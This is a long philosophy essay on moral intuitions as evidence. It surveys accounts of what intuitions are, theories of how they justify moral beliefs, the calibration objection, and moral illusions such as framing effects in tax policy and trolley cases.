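# Moral Illusions and Moral Intuitions as Evidence

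## What moral intuitions are

A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to her and she has not inferred it from her other beliefs. For example, it seems to nearly everybody that torturing an animal for fun is wrong, even before anyone has given an argument for it. Moral philosophers rely on intuitions to choose between general theories of right and wrong. They apply a theory to an imagined case, and if what it implies about the case seems badly mistaken, they count that against the theory. Whether they should rely on intuitions in this way is a long-standing dispute in moral epistemology, the study of how people could know moral claims or be justified in believing them. In recent decades, psychologists have joined the dispute with experiments on where intuitions come from and what changes them.

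### Three pairs of cases

In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and save the five. *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke's survey of the field, reports that people tend to say they should pull the lever in Switch but should not push the man in Footbridge. Intervening kills one person and saves five in both cases, so anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters has to explain away one of the two reactions.

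The early evidence for these reactions was informal. Philippa Foot, who devised the problem, gave the choice to the trolley's driver. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she had asked thought the driver may turn the trolley. When she replaced the driver with a bystander, she reported only her own feeling that the bystander may turn it too, and acknowledged that some readers might feel more discomfort about this case.

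The second pair comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while refugees were dying in East Bengal. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will muddy his clothes, and Singer expected no one to disagree. If the child is instead thousands of miles away and a small donation would save her, Singer observed, most people see nothing wrong with keeping the money, and they buy new clothes without shame. Yet it also seems true that distance makes no moral difference in itself. Anyone who wants to keep all three intuitions must find some other difference between the two cases. Singer rejected two obvious candidates. He argued that aid workers on the spot can direct a donation almost as effectively as a neighbour could, and that the presence of other people who might help does not excuse a man who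 watches the child drown.

The third pair compares whole populations. One world has ten billion people, all with a high quality of life. The other has people whose lives are all barely worth living, but so many more of them that their total welfare is larger. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each would have one trillion units in total, while two trillion people with one unit each would have two trillion. If a larger total is always better, the second world is better. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who set up the comparison, named that result the Repugnant Conclusion, and most other philosophers also find it repugnant.

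These reactions concern particular cases, but general claims can seem true in the same way. Bedke's two examples are that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, and that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

### Four accounts

Philosophers agree fairly well on examples of intuitions but much less on what kind of mental state an intuition is. The simplest view is that an intuition is a belief. David Lewis held that our intuitions are "simply opinions", some firmer than others. This view is attractive because it doesn't require a new kind of mental state. A narrower version counts only beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them. That is still too broad, since it includes the belief that it is raining, formed by looking out of the window, though restricting the subject matter might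 fix this. A more serious problem is that people keep intuitions whose content they no longer believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) illustrates this with paradoxes, which are sets of claims that each seem true but cannot all be true. Someone who solves a paradox by rejecting one of its claims often finds that the claim seems as true as it did before.

A person can stop believing a claim and still be inclined to believe it, so perhaps the intuition is the inclination. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that move us towards a belief without making us hold it. As it stands, this is far too broad, because I may be disposed to form the belief that a dog is nearby if I turn my head, and that disposition is not an intuition. Ernest Sosa narrowed the account to dispositions to believe a claim merely on the basis of understanding it. George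 Bealer objected that a person can have such a disposition while nothing relevant is going on in her mind. For example, someone driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed to accept an axiom without its striking her as true at that moment. How serious this objection is depends on whether an intuition has to be a conscious episode, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

Bealer himself held that an intuition is a seeming, a conscious state in which something appears true. Seeming is distinct from believing, just as a stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. His example of an intuition was one of de Morgan's laws, rules of logic about "and", "or" and "not". On first reading, the law often seems neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Much of the recent defence of intuitions depends on this account, including Michael Huemer's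 phenomenal conservatism, the principle that when something seems true, that gives us some justification for believing it.

Timothy Williamson reported that he was aware of no intellectual seeming beyond his conscious inclination to believe. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, argues that there is no need in ethics to posit a special state that resembles perception. Moral intuitions arise without effort, feel compelling, and can outlast a contrary belief, but ordinary emotions do the same. Someone can know that bungee jumping is safe and still fear it. Cecchini also doubts that moral intuitions have any one characteristic feel. It seems a truism that enjoyment is better than suffering, but it probably takes some thought to see that one may turn the trolley.

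I think Cecchini's argument is a good one against a special faculty of intellectual perception, and that it leaves the phenomenon where it was.

A claim can still seem true to a person who rejects it. "Seeming" is a convenient word for this state, whether it turns out to be an emotion, an inclination or something else.

Psychologists usually define moral intuitions by how the mind produces them. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which makes no demands on working memory (the store that holds information while a person reasons with it), from slow, controlled thinking, which does. On this account, moral intuitions are products of fast thinking. The standard illustration is Jonathan Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no apparent harm. Many of the people Haidt and his colleagues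 interviewed found the act wrong but could not explain why. As Cecchini notes, speed and automaticity are matters of degree, and speed, effortlessness and lack of control need not occur together. Joshua Greene has since used the distinction between fast and slow thinking to attack one family of moral views. However, the distinction does not separate intuitions from hunches and impulses, which Bedke points out probably also come from fast thinking, even though many of them involve no claim that seems true. Defining an intuition by its origin is still compatible with its being a seeming.

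### The consequentialist and the surgeon

The choice between these accounts matters when someone's intuition differs from their belief. In Thomson's version of Transplant, a surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he says no. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate without his consent.

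Act consequentialists hold that the right act is whichever one has the best consequences, which, taken at face value, implies that the operation is right. Bedke thinks it plausible that many of them still have the intuition that it is wrong, although they do not believe that it is. If intuitions are beliefs, such a consequentialist has this intuition only if she holds contradictory beliefs. If they are inclinations, she has it only while she feels some pull towards agreeing. If they are seemings, she has it, and it conflicts with her theory whatever she believes. On the dual-process account, she can have a fast belief that the operation is wrong alongside a slow belief that it is permissible.

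The choice between these accounts affects what counts as evidence. On the simple belief account, a consequentialist can get rid of an intuition that conflicts with her theory by becoming convinced of the theory, but evidence against a theory should not disappear merely because people come to believe it. The seeming account avoids this problem because the intuition can persist after her beliefs change.

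It also makes intuitions hard to measure. On a questionnaire the consequentialist will tick "permissible", and the researcher will count her among the people who find the operation acceptable, but she is reporting her judgment rather than her intuition. John Bengson has raised this objection to experimental work on intuitions, and it applies to any study that asks people only for their verdicts.

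Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that on long-disputed philosophical questions, most people have both of the opposing intuitions. He adds that forcing participants to choose one answer hides this, since an even split then seems to show that different people have different intuitions. In one study he reanalysed, Oisín Deery and colleagues had participants rate statements about free will separately. Some statements said that deciding by one's own values is enough to make one the ultimate source of a decision, and others said that it is not enough. Most participants agreed with both kinds. In another, Vilius Dranseika asked which of two ships is the original, the one repaired with new planks or the one rebuilt from the old planks, and most people chose the option that both answers make sense.

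The free-will result is weaker than it looks, because agreement with the two positions was positively correlated, which may reflect some people's tendency to agree with most statements on a questionnaire. Knobe relies more on theory for trolley cases. Fiery Cushman has proposed that one mental process estimates an act's consequences while another attaches a value directly to the act, so pushing the man can seem both permissible and wrong to the same person. Knobe calls his conclusions provisional, but if he is right, a 50–50 split on Footbridge would not show that half the participants lack the intuition that pushing is wrong.

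### Hunches, emotions and opinions

In ordinary English, "intuition" can also mean a hunch about a matter of fact, as when a mother has an "intuition" that her son did not commit the burglary. People have moral hunches too, and Cecchini separates these from intuitions by strength, because people who guess do not find their own answers especially convincing and give them up easily. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree. The intuition that killing babies is wrong, for example, is very strong, while the intuition that one may turn the trolley is weaker.

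Emotions are harder to distinguish from moral intuitions, because some philosophers think that certain intuitions are emotions. Antti Kauppinen, for example, holds that indignation presents an act as unjust in roughly the way that sight presents an apple as green. But many emotions influence moral opinion without presenting anything as right or wrong. Cecchini imagines a man called Clark, whose friends have convinced him that veganism is permissible. Clark is still inclined to think it wrong because he is attached to eating meat. He resents having his habits questioned, and on Cecchini's view this resentment is not a moral intuition.

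People can mistake their own familiar opinions for intuitions. If everyone around someone has always treated a rule as obvious, she may never have noticed whether it seems true to her when she thinks about it. Considered judgments differ from both opinions and intuitions. They are moral judgments made with care, adequate information and no obvious source of distortion. They often begin from intuitions but sometimes end up contradicting them. The consequentialist's verdict on the surgeon may well be a considered judgment.

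### From Price to Ross

British philosophers were arguing about most of this long before there were experiments. In 1758, Richard Price argued against philosophers who traced morality to feeling. He held that the understanding grasps right and wrong directly and that feelings of approval follow. To the suggestion that the eternal misery of an innocent being merely appears wrong, he asked what reason there was to doubt the appearance. In the late nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick warned against mistaking blind impulses, vague sentiments, half-conscious inferences and familiar opinions for intuitions. He wanted any supposedly self-evident principle to be clear, survive careful reflection, fit with the others and not be denied by experts. One of his own principles was that any one person's good matters as much as anyone else's, and he used it to argue for utilitarianism. W. D. Ross argued against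 utilitarianism in 1930. He said that the plain man thinks he should keep a promise because he made it, and does not first work out whether keeping it will produce the most good. For Ross, "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. Such convictions are closer to considered judgments than to seemings, which, as Bedke observes, only later philosophers treated as data.

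### Evidence of what?

Ross's comparison with science raises the question of what the data are about. Price and Ross were moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, the intuition that pushing the man is wrong is somewhat like a thermometer reading, which is useful evidence if something connects it to the facts. Realists need to explain what connects moral intuitions to moral facts.

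Moral anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts. Some hold that moral judgments are not beliefs but something more like desires. Others hold that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on people's attitudes, perhaps the attitudes they would have after thinking things through. On these views, intuitions can still indicate a person's deeper commitments, including ones she has never put into words. They can also mislead, since a passing reaction may conflict with nearly everything else she cares about.

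The persistence of the consequentialist's reaction to the surgeon is some evidence of her own commitments, because a reaction that survives years of contrary argument probably reflects something she cares about. Persistence alone is much weaker evidence of an independent fact, since a stick in water goes on looking bent even to someone who knows it is straight.

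## How an intuition could support a moral claim

Anyone who treats the intuition about the surgeon as evidence has to explain why a claim should be more credible because it seems true. Philosophers have proposed explanations based on what it takes to understand a moral claim, the mere fact that it seems true, the reliability of the process that produces the intuition, and people's mastery of moral concepts.

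An intuition is different from its content. When a philosopher argues against act consequentialism, her premise is that the surgeon may not operate, which is a claim about surgery, not about her mind. The fact that she has the intuition matters only when someone asks what entitles her to the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition recommends understanding the dispute this way: having the intuition gives her some justification for believing its content, and she can then use that content to test theories.

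### Self-evidence

Robert Audi calls a truth self-evident if anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it because of that understanding. Russ Shafer-Landau's definition is similar but also requires her to consider the claim attentively. Bedke points out that a self-evident claim in this sense need not be obvious, although that is what the word means in ordinary speech. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Most people have to think for a moment before surrogacy occurs to them, but then they need no further evidence.

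This example is plausibly analytic, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean, like the claim that vixens are female. It is easy to see how understanding an analytic claim could justify believing it. But most moral claims that intuitionists call self-evident do not seem analytic. For example, someone who denies that promising gives her a reason to do what she promised does not obviously contradict herself.

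Understanding most synthetic claims (those that are not analytic) is not enough to justify believing them. Sarah McGrath's example is the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Nearly everyone finds this obvious, but someone who had never learned what smoking does to the lungs could understand it perfectly without being justified in believing it. Defenders of self-evidence need to explain how the claim about promises differs from the claim about smoking.

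Audi proposes that one concept can contain another even when the claim connecting them is not analytic. He thinks the concept of a moral reason contains the idea of avoiding pain in this way, so anyone who grasps the concept can see that the pain of a red-hot poker is a reason not to burn someone with it. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that people can grasp the essences of certain kinds of act and see, for example, that protecting one's children from lethal danger is by its nature something there is strong moral reason to do. Both proposals explain how people could reach moral truths through understanding if they have the right kind of insight, but a sceptic will ask why anyone should think they have it.

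Self-evidence might also support fewer intuitions than philosophers rely on. Ross thought it self-evident that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act and that harming someone counts against it. He denied that it is self-evident what to do when such considerations conflict, as they always do in trolley cases. H. A. Prichard, by contrast, thought that particular obligations could be self-evident too. Audi defines self-evident claims as truths, so a mistaken intuition never has this kind of support, however clear it seems.

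### Seeming true

According to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, any belief that someone holds because it seems true has some justification, even if the belief is mistaken, though further information can defeat that justification. Huemer applies the principle to intuition, sight and memory. A woman who seems to remember locking her car has some justification for believing that she locked it, without first having to prove that her memory is good. The principle is attractive partly because justification has to start somewhere, and a seeming is a good place to start because nobody has to justify having one.

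A prejudice can seem true too. Suppose a man grew up among people who despised a lower caste, and it now simply seems to him that its members deserve less than he does, though he has not inferred this from anything. According to Huemer's principle, he has some justification for believing it, which is hard to accept.

A defender can reply that this man's justification is easy to defeat. If he learns that his upbringing would have given him the same reaction whatever the members of the caste deserved, he has an undercutting defeater. Huemer puts less trust in intuitions that culture, self-interest or strong emotion may have shaped, and more in formal ones about how comparisons of better and worse fit together. A defender can also point out that many prejudices, unlike this man's, are only familiar opinions, which do not seem true to the people who hold them once they think carefully.

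But a man who never learns where his reaction came from keeps his justification. How bad this is depends on what justification is. If it means responding sensibly to how things appear, he may have some, as a buyer fooled by a good forgery does. If it requires a connection with the facts, he has none.

### Reliability

Reliabilists hold that an intuition justifies a belief only if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. On this view, if the man's upbringing filled him with false beliefs about other people, his reaction does not justify a belief, however strong the reaction is.

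In a standard objection to reliabilism, an evil demon deceives people whose experiences are exactly like ours. Most of their beliefs are false, yet they seem as justified as we are. Even philosophers who accept this objection typically agree that a source no longer supports a belief once we have good reason to think the source unreliable.

The more pressing objection in ethics is that nobody can check whether moral intuitions are mostly true. Checking would require a list of moral truths obtained in some other way, and no such list exists. This does not refute the reliabilist, because a process can be reliable without anyone knowing it, as a child's eyesight is before anyone tests it. But it means the reliabilist can say only that moral intuitions justify beliefs if they are mostly true, which doesn't tell someone whether to trust her reaction to the surgeon.

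### Competence with concepts

Some philosophers argue that understanding a concept makes a person's intuitions about it reliable. A person who has a concept has criteria for applying it, even if she cannot put them into words. For example, someone who knows what a bribe is can recognise one in a story she has never heard before. On this account, an intuition about a case is the result of applying a concept purely on the basis of competence with it. If having a concept partly consists in applying it correctly in most cases, her intuitions must be mostly right. Robert Cowan has suggested that Ross's duties could be understood as implicit commitments of anyone who has the relevant moral concepts.

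Bedke's main objection is that the account would make too many people incompetent with moral terms. A consequentialist who thinks about the surgeon case for thirty years and concludes that the surgeon may operate might be mistaken, but she does not misuse the word "wrong" as someone who denied that vixens are female would misuse "vixen". Her opponents understand what she is saying, which is why they argue with her. A defender could restrict the account to moral claims that no competent speaker denies. But those claims would rarely help anyone choose between moral theories, since supporters of each theory would already accept them.

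Applying a concept correctly is also different from knowing what to do. In a society that practised duelling, a competent speaker could tell which insults dishonoured a man, but it would not follow that the man had a good reason to fight.

### The probability calculation

Probability offers a way to ask whether an intuition is evidence without first settling what justification is. Nevin Climenhaga proposes that one thing is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable, given everything else one knows. Whether an intuition does this depends on how likely the person would be to have it if the claim were true and how likely she would be to have it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the intuition if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, she multiplies:

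odds after the intuition = odds before the intuition × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone would find a moral claim intuitive with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if she began with even odds, the intuition would raise them to two to one, a probability of two in three. For example, if she considered 200 such claims, half of them true, she would find 80 true ones and 40 false ones intuitive, so 80 of the 120 intuitive claims would be true.

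If both probabilities were 0.8, then 80 true claims and 80 false ones would seem true to her, so her intuition would not be evidence that a claim is true. Likewise, the man would have had his prejudice against the caste whether or not it was true, so it isn't evidence, even though it may feel as compelling to him as any other intuition.

The support depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how often she has the intuition, so probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04 would give the same support. The absence of an intuition can also be evidence. With the original numbers, a claim would fail to seem true to her with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, so this failure should lower even odds to one to three.

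The proportion of true claims among those she considers matters a great deal. Suppose that only 100 out of 1,000 are true. Then 80 true claims and 360 false ones would seem true to her, so only 18 per cent of the claims she found intuitive would be true. This is awkward for reliabilists, because whether her intuitions are mostly true depends on which claims she happens to consider, even though her sensitivity to the truth has not changed.

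Nobody has measured these probabilities for moral intuitions, and it isn't even clear what such a probability would mean. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true, are true in every possible situation. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what intuitions she would have had in a situation where a true principle was false, because no such situation is possible.

The usual way around this is to treat the probabilities as degrees of expectation. A mathematician can ask how surprising it would be for a good colleague to believe a conjecture if it were false, even though its truth is not a matter of chance. This reading also works for moral claims, but people will disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks upbringing or evolution would have produced the intuition even if the claim were false will put the two probabilities close together.

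### The calibration objection

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, noted that philosophers adjust their theories to fit their intuitions in much the same way that scientists adjust theories to fit observations. But he argued that scientists may rely on observations because they can calibrate the instruments that produce them. When people asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were artefacts of his telescope, the proper response was to point it at something of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. The resulting argument against intuitions has two premises:

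1. A person is justified in believing what a source indicates only if she has independent justification for believing that the source is reliable.
2. Nobody has independent justification for believing that intuitions are reliable.

It follows that nobody is justified in believing what her intuitions indicate.

To support the claim that intuitions have no independent check, Cummins considered what testing them would require. Irikefe sets out Cummins's conditions in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. The tester needs a list of correct answers about the subject matter, and she can't get them from intuition or from any other source that itself needs checking. She also can't use only questions on which everyone already agrees, because then the test would be pointless. Cummins thought only a complete theory of the subject would meet these conditions, and anyone who had one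 would no longer need intuitions. He concluded that philosophical intuition is useless, "since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

The standard reply is that perception and memory could not meet this demand either. An optician can test a patient's sight with a chart, but she uses her own eyes to read it. Someone can check her memory against a diary, but to find out how often her memory has been right, she must remember the earlier checks. If every source needs an independent check before anyone may trust it, then so does the source used for the check, and no source will ever pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry adds that anyone who defends the demand must rely on intuitions about justification.

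This reply seems to defeat the demand that we check every source before trusting it. But it doesn't show that moral intuition is as trustworthy as sight, because a fortune-teller could also say that everyone has to trust something without checking it first.

Brian Weatherson pointed out that our senses can check one another. For example, a person who sees a step can also feel it with her foot. Irikefe replies that nobody has certified touch either, so this is like testing one uncalibrated thermometer with another. But if two uncalibrated thermometers agree on a hundred readings, some hot and some cold, that is good evidence that both respond to temperature, unless something makes them err together. Sight and touch regularly agree in this way. A similarly independent check on moral intuitions is hard to find. Intuitions about cases may agree with intuitions about principles, but if both come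 from the same upbringing, they could easily be wrong together.

People also tend to find out when they have misperceived something. Avner Baz observes that a person who misperceives may bump her head, while a philosopher who misjudges an imagined case can at worst find that the consensus among philosophers is against her.

Irikefe answers with a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations. Among Trump voters, 15 per cent said that the half-empty photograph, from Trump's inauguration, showed more people, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. This shows that people can resist correction when they have something at stake. However, the researchers could tell from the photographs which answers were wrong, while ethicists who suspect a widespread moral mistake have nothing comparable to check.

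A less demanding kind of calibration might work. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued that a tester can start with trusted answers to only some questions, if she also has a theory of how the instrument works that justifies extending the results to others. They thought philosophers did not yet have a suitable combination of answers and theory but might find one later.

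Irikefe thinks that intuitions can already be checked against trusted answers, which for him are everyday judgments, such as the judgment that a particular act was cruel. His theory is that people use the same abilities to judge imagined cases, at least when the events described could easily happen. He also cites a study in which Edouard Machery and colleagues gave people in 23 countries a story about a character who believed something true. Roughly 70 to 90 per cent agreed that the character did not know it.

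The agreement is evidence against a cultural bias, but people everywhere could share the same mistake. Irikefe's proposal also works less well for morality, because a judgment that an act was cruel is already a moral judgment. Someone who doubts all moral intuitions has no reason to trust that judgment. The proposal is more useful to people who accept some everyday moral judgments and want to know how far to trust the rest.

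For them, the lack of an independent check is a reason to give an intuition less weight, but not necessarily none. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that her intuitions respond to moral truth. If they do, she would have the intuition with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, as before. If they don't, she would have it with probability 0.6 either way. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so if she began 50 per cent confident in the claim, the intuition should raise her confidence to 58 per cent, instead of the 67 per cent it would reach if she were sure her intuitions responded to moral truth. Cummins thought that intuitions most plausibly come from tacit theories that are very likely to be inaccurate. Anyone who agrees with him should expect intuitions to provide much less support.

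### Whether ethicists use intuitions as evidence

These difficulties would matter less if moral philosophers did not use intuitions as evidence. In *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, Herok (2023) rejects the common view that when ethicists justify a claim, they treat the fact that they have an intuition as evidence that the intuition is true. He accepts that they often use premises that are intuitive, but he remarks that they also use premises formulated by carbon-based life forms, and nobody thinks that this is what supports those premises.

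Herok's main evidence is how ethicists write. If they relied on intuitions in the way he denies, some would presumably say an act is wrong because it seems wrong. Instead, they give reasons. For example, Thomson asked her friends about a version of Switch in which the bystander can throw the switch only by using, without permission, a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. Her friends thought the bystander may do this, but Thomson did not find it obvious. She concluded that they were right because the man's property right was trivial, without trying to work out whose intuition was stronger or more common.

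In 2008, Judith Jarvis Thomson gave up her view that the bystander may turn the trolley even in the original case. Alexander Friedman had persuaded her that nobody had managed to explain why doing so would be permissible.

Herok thinks intuitions help philosophers make arguments clear and persuasive, and decide where to look for reasons. He compares them to a detective's hunch, which may lead her to fingerprints and witnesses but which she would not present in court.

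Herok is probably right that philosophers rarely write "it seems so, therefore it is so". But he counts something as evidence in the relevant sense only if a philosopher offers it publicly. He allows that the detective may privately treat her hunch as evidence of who committed the crime. Philosophers might likewise believe a premise because it seems true and then publish other reasons for it. Thomson's later argument also relies on the claim that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, which she called "intuitively plausible". Herok denies that she was treating its plausibility as evidence, but the passage is at least unclear on this.

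If Herok is right, it remains unclear what justifies the reasons themselves. Thomson's argument about the nail file depends on the claim that a minor property right matters less than five lives. A reader can ask why she should believe that, and eventually the answers will run out. Herok suggests that arguments often start from common ground, the claims a writer expects her readers to accept already. This explains why Thomson didn't have to defend the claim, but not why anyone was justified in accepting it. In a slave-owning society, the common ground would have included some terrible claims.

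### Intuitions without independent moral facts

Anti-realists can explain more easily than realists why an intuition should count as evidence. Suppose a moral claim is true for a person if she would accept it after learning more and thinking it through. Her present intuition and her later view would both come from the same mind, so the intuition is probably some evidence of what that view would be. She can partly test this by noticing which reactions she still has after learning new facts or hearing the other side. The test is imperfect because a persuasive friend or a bad mood may have influenced her later views too.

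Other anti-realists think that moral judgments are not beliefs. It is less clear that they can call an intuition evidence that a claim is true, but they can still give it weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a person's judgments, which express her moral outlook, from principles, which are candidate representations of it. If a principle conflicts with a strong intuition, that is a sign that the principle may misrepresent what she cares about. Gilbert Harman objected that philosophers who use intuitions to test principles are testing them only against their own moral sensibility, not against the world. These anti-realists can reply that they are trying to understand that sensibility.

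If moral truth depends on each person's considered attitudes, it is harder to criticise a man who despises a lower caste. His contempt may depend on false beliefs about its members, and it might disappear if he knew them better. But if it survived full information and careful thought, he would not be mistaken by his own standards, though other people could still condemn him by theirs. A realist can say he is simply wrong, but she then has to explain why her intuitions are better connected to the moral facts than his.

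## What makes a moral intuition an illusion

Philosophers who distrust moral intuitions often compare them to optical illusions. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer figure, two horizontal lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with arrowheads that point inwards. The first line looks shorter, even to someone who has just measured both.

Bruers (2015), in *Op zoek naar morele illusies* ("Looking for Moral Illusions"), attributes the effect to how the brain handles perspective. The brain constantly corrects the flat image on the retina to work out the sizes of objects at different distances, and it wrongly applies the same correction to flat drawings. Mizrahi, in *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, cites a 1963 study by Marshall Segall and colleagues. The study found substantial differences in susceptibility to the illusion across fifteen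 societies, so a systematic illusion need not be universal.

By analogy, a moral illusion is a moral intuition that is mistaken, arises systematically from how the mind works, and persists after the person has recognised the mistake. Most moral errors lack at least one of these features. A nurse who refuses a painkiller to a patient in agony may seem to be acting wrongly, but the impression will normally disappear once an observer learns that the patient is allergic to the drug. A tired juror may misjudge a case, but her lapses have no consistent direction and she would probably not repeat them after a night's sleep. When two people disagree about euthanasia, at least one may be mistaken, but the disagreement does not show which one, or that the mistake is systematic.

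Some writers use the term more loosely. *Moral Illusions Explained*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped, applies it to self-serving bias and to the tendency to think that victims deserved what happened to them. Both are tendencies to make mistakes, and they may or may not produce illusions. Suppose two business partners did equal work, and each feels entitled to 60 per cent of the profits. One of them is under a moral illusion only if 60 per cent still seems fair to her after she accepts that it isn't.

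A moral intuition that persists against a person's beliefs is an illusion only if the intuition is wrong. Colin McGinn, in *Moral Seeming*, suggests that homosexual sex might go on seeming wrong to someone who has come to believe that it is not wrong. That is a plausible moral illusion only because the new belief is correct. McGinn also suspects that slavery seemed wrong, at some level, to people who owned slaves and believed they were entitled to. They too had a reaction that contradicted their belief and that they could not get rid of, but it was not an illusion, because slavery is wrong.

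### Ethics without a ruler

Anyone who doubts that two lines in an optical illusion are equal can measure them, but ethics has no comparable test that all sides accept. W. D. Ross called moral convictions the data of ethics but accepted that some of them are illusory. He said that people should reject a conviction when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Other writers have looked for judgments that change when nothing relevant has changed, or for causes that would have produced an intuition whether or not it was true.

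The economist Thomas Schelling gave his Harvard students a problem in which their judgments changed in this way. Zwolinski's *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive* retells the story from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Schelling asked whether the tax exemption for having a child should be larger for rich families than for poor ones, and almost all the students said no. He then pointed out that the government could instead treat a family with two children as standard and impose a surcharge on families with fewer, and asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. The students said no again.

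McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested the example with tax bills like these:

| | Couple earning $25,000 | Couple earning $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax with two children | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Tax without children | $4,000 | $33,000 |
| Difference | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The same tax bills for poor and rich couples, with and without children, can seem fair or unfair depending on which couples' tax is treated as the standard. If the standard is the tax on a childless couple, having two children saves a poor couple $1,000 and a rich couple $3,000, which seems unfair to the poor. If the standard is the tax on a couple with two children, a poor childless couple pays a surcharge of $1,000 and a rich one pays $3,000, which seems reasonable, or even too lenient towards the rich.

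The conflict does not depend on these amounts. Let P be the difference that children make to the poor couple's bill, and R the difference they make to the rich couple's. No tax schedule can satisfy both intuitions, because an exemption that is no larger for the rich requires R to be no greater than P, while a surcharge that is larger for the rich requires R to be greater than P.

McCaffery and Baron asked 49 people online to judge such schedules, described sometimes as bonuses and sometimes as surcharges. For couples with one earner, 19 people judged that the child bonuses gave too much to the rich and that the surcharges on the childless took too much from the poor. One person showed the opposite pattern, and 29 showed neither. Stefan Traub's earlier study of 219 employees of German firms did not support Schelling's hypothesis. The reversal is probably less common than the classroom story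 suggests.

Kahneman concluded that in this example there is no underlying preference for the wording to distort, because "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". He seems right about the size of the difference. Someone who has seen both descriptions has one intuition that R should not exceed P and another that it should, and the two descriptions are equally accurate. But both reactions favour the poor, and she can still act on her concern for them by changing what each couple pays overall. For example, she could set the difference at $1,000 for everyone and charge the rich couple $34,000 with children and $35,000 without. She may still find it unfair that the childless poor pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. To decide how large the difference should be, she needs some other consideration, such as what it costs each family to raise a child.

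A defender of the students could say that the description matters morally, because a government that imposes a surcharge on childless people implies that they have done something wrong. This might justify preferring bonuses to surcharges, as McCaffery and Baron's participants generally did, but it does not explain why the comparison between rich and poor should reverse.

The tax example is unusually clear because arithmetic shows that the descriptions are equivalent. In most moral cases, people disagree about which differences are relevant, as they do about Switch and Footbridge. Even when everyone agrees that nothing relevant has changed, we can conclude only that at least one of the two conflicting judgments is mistaken. Consistent judgments can also be mistaken, as when someone applies the same prejudice in every case.

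### Conflict with firmer commitments

Bruers defines moral illusions as persistent moral intuitions that conflict with a coherent system of other intuitions and principles. He wanted a method that people could use even if there are no moral facts, so he first shows how someone could detect the Müller-Lyer illusion without assuming that she has access to the real lengths of the lines. The lines seem to her to differ in length. It also seems to her that a ruler keeps its length when she moves it, and that a line's length does not depend on what is drawn around it. The lines appear equal both when she measures them with the ruler and when she covers the arrowheads, so these two principles support each other. To keep her impression that the lines differ, she would have to invent a very strange geometry, and nearly everyone would rather give up the impression.

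Bruers applies the method to two trolley cases. In one, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a loop of track that leads back towards the five, and only the body of a heavy man on the loop will stop it. The other is essentially Footbridge. In research by Marc Hauser and colleagues, about half the participants accepted pulling the lever and about a tenth accepted pushing the man. Bruers argues that this difference is an illusion, because the bystander uses the man's body to stop the trolley in both cases, and it should not matter whether the trolley moves towards the man or the man towards the trolley.

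This leaves open which reaction to give up. A consequentialist would conclude that pushing the man is permissible. Bruers notes that one could instead conclude that pulling the lever is wrong, which would preserve everyone's right not to be used merely as a means.

A person who relies on coherence also has to assume that her firmest commitments are mostly right, or else that moral truth depends on them. With the lines, it is safe to trust the ruler, because people who trust rulers can build tables that don't wobble. But suppose a man's firmest conviction is that his caste is superior. He could use the same method to dismiss his occasional sympathy for a member of a lower caste as an illusion.

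### Favouring our own species

Bruers thinks that speciesism, which is discrimination based on species, rests on a moral illusion. He compares species membership to the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion, which change how long a line looks but not how long it is. Species membership likewise affects how much an individual seems to matter but is irrelevant to how much she does. He belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but also to the great apes, the primates and the mammals, and he sees no reason why one of these groups should determine who has rights. The boundary of the human species is also blurred, because a continuous chain of ancestors connects humans to every other species, with no point at which an individual suddenly stops being human. If all the creatures in between were still alive, it would be hard to say where the higher moral status began.

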